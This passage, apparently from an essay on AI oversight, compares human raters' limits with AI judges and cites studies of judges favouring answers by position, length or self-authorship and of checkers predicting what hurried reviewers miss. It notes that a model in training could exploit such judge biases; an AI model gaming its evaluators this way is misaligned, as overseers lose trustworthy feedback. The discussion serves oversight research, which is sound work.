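| Limited counterfactual reasoning | A rater doesn't consider what would have happened if the agent had acted differently | Perhaps, by describing the alternatives |
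| Expertise-limited verification | A rater can't follow a proof | Only if the judge is better than she is at finding errors |

Low engagement belongs mostly to the third row, where AI judges have their clearest advantage. But AI judges have biases too. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which they favoured answers because of position or length, or because the judge had written them. A model in training could exploit these preferences as easily as a hurried person's. An AI judge trained on hurried ratings may also have learned the raters' shortcuts.

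AI judges may be more useful for predicting what a hurried person would miss. Solutions that fooled Kirchner and colleagues' small checkers also tended to fool people who had 45 seconds to judge them. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, whether a program passed the two easiest tests predicted a person's verdict almost as well as another person's verdict did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). A designer could therefore use a weak checker to reject confusing explanations before paying anyone to read them. She would still need to test the explanations on real reviewers to learn how well they work late in a shift, because these experiments didn't reproduce fatigue, boredom or impatience in AI judges.
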